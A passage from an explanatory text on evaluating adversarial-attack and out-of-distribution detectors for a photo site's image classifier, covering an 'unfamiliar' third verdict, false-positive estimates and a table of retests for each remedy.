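GIT doesn't identify the kind of problem it has detected. A probability of 0.9 could result from random noise, an image of a house number or an attack. The values from individual layers might help tell these apart, but the experiments didn't test this. *TASTE* (2026) also evaluates an OOD detection method on new datasets, corruptions and attacks, treating all three as forms of distribution shift.

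### "Unfamiliar" as a third verdict

A system could use two scores, one for signs of an attack and one for unfamiliarity, and mark each image as "clean", "attacked" or "unfamiliar". For unfamiliar images, the photo site could withhold the classifier's label and ask a person to check, without accusing the uploader of an attack.

Some evidence suggests that attack scores and OOD scores can measure different things. Chen and colleagues made PGD attacks of size 1/255 against CIFAR classifiers and found that OOD detectors generally classified the attacked images as in-distribution. An OOD check therefore wouldn't necessarily mislabel ordinary attacks as OOD images, though larger perturbations might give a different result.

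Suppose the photo site's unfamiliarity check labels 90% of clean sketches and 5% of clean photographs "unfamiliar", and the system looks for attacks only among the remaining images. If the unfamiliarity and attack scores are independent within each domain, the number of clean images flagged as attacked falls from about 6,960 to 4,730. For sketches alone, it falls from about 2,210 to 220. But the check also labels 9,250 clean images "unfamiliar", and reviewing all of them would take longer than reviewing the original false alarms.

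Attacked sketches are harder to categorise. Karunanayake and colleagues note that methods designed to handle both attacks and unfamiliar inputs leave out attacked unfamiliar images. ATOM includes them by adding an "OOD" class to the classifier and training it on both clean and perturbed unfamiliar images. Because both kinds get the same label, the output doesn't show whether a sketch has been attacked.

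Attackers can also choose which verdict to aim for. They can make an unfamiliar image look familiar to an OOD detector, as Sehwag and colleagues did, or make a perturbed photograph look unfamiliar so that it avoids the "attacked" verdict. The second attack would be a serious weakness if the site published labels for unfamiliar images without checking them.

### Testing again after each change

A remedy for false positives changes which images the system accepts, so earlier results no longer apply. The evaluator should freeze the new version and repeat the clean and attacked tests in every domain, including ordinary photographs. The evaluator should also run tests specific to each remedy.

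| Remedy | Further tests on clean images | Further tests on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds | FPR when the system, not the evaluator, assigns the domain | Attack the classifier, detector and domain label together |
| Wider clean set | FPR in a domain missing from the enlarged set | Move attacked images towards the new references |
| Allowance for natural shift | FPR for batches from a domain that played no part in setting ε | Vary the attacked share of each batch, for example 1%, 5% and 20% |
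| Staged checks | Pass rate at every stage, and how often the same image fails several | Target the stage that can accept an image early, then the whole system |
| Third verdict | Share of photographs, sketches and unknown objects given each verdict | Push images towards "clean" and towards "unfamiliar" |

When the system gives an attacked image the third verdict, "unfamiliar", the evaluator should count the attack as stopped only if the system withholds the image's label. The evaluator should separately report how many attacks the system identified as attacks.

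If the photo site uses its sketches to set a threshold or expand the clean set, it needs another unseen domain for testing, such as the tattoos in COCO-O.
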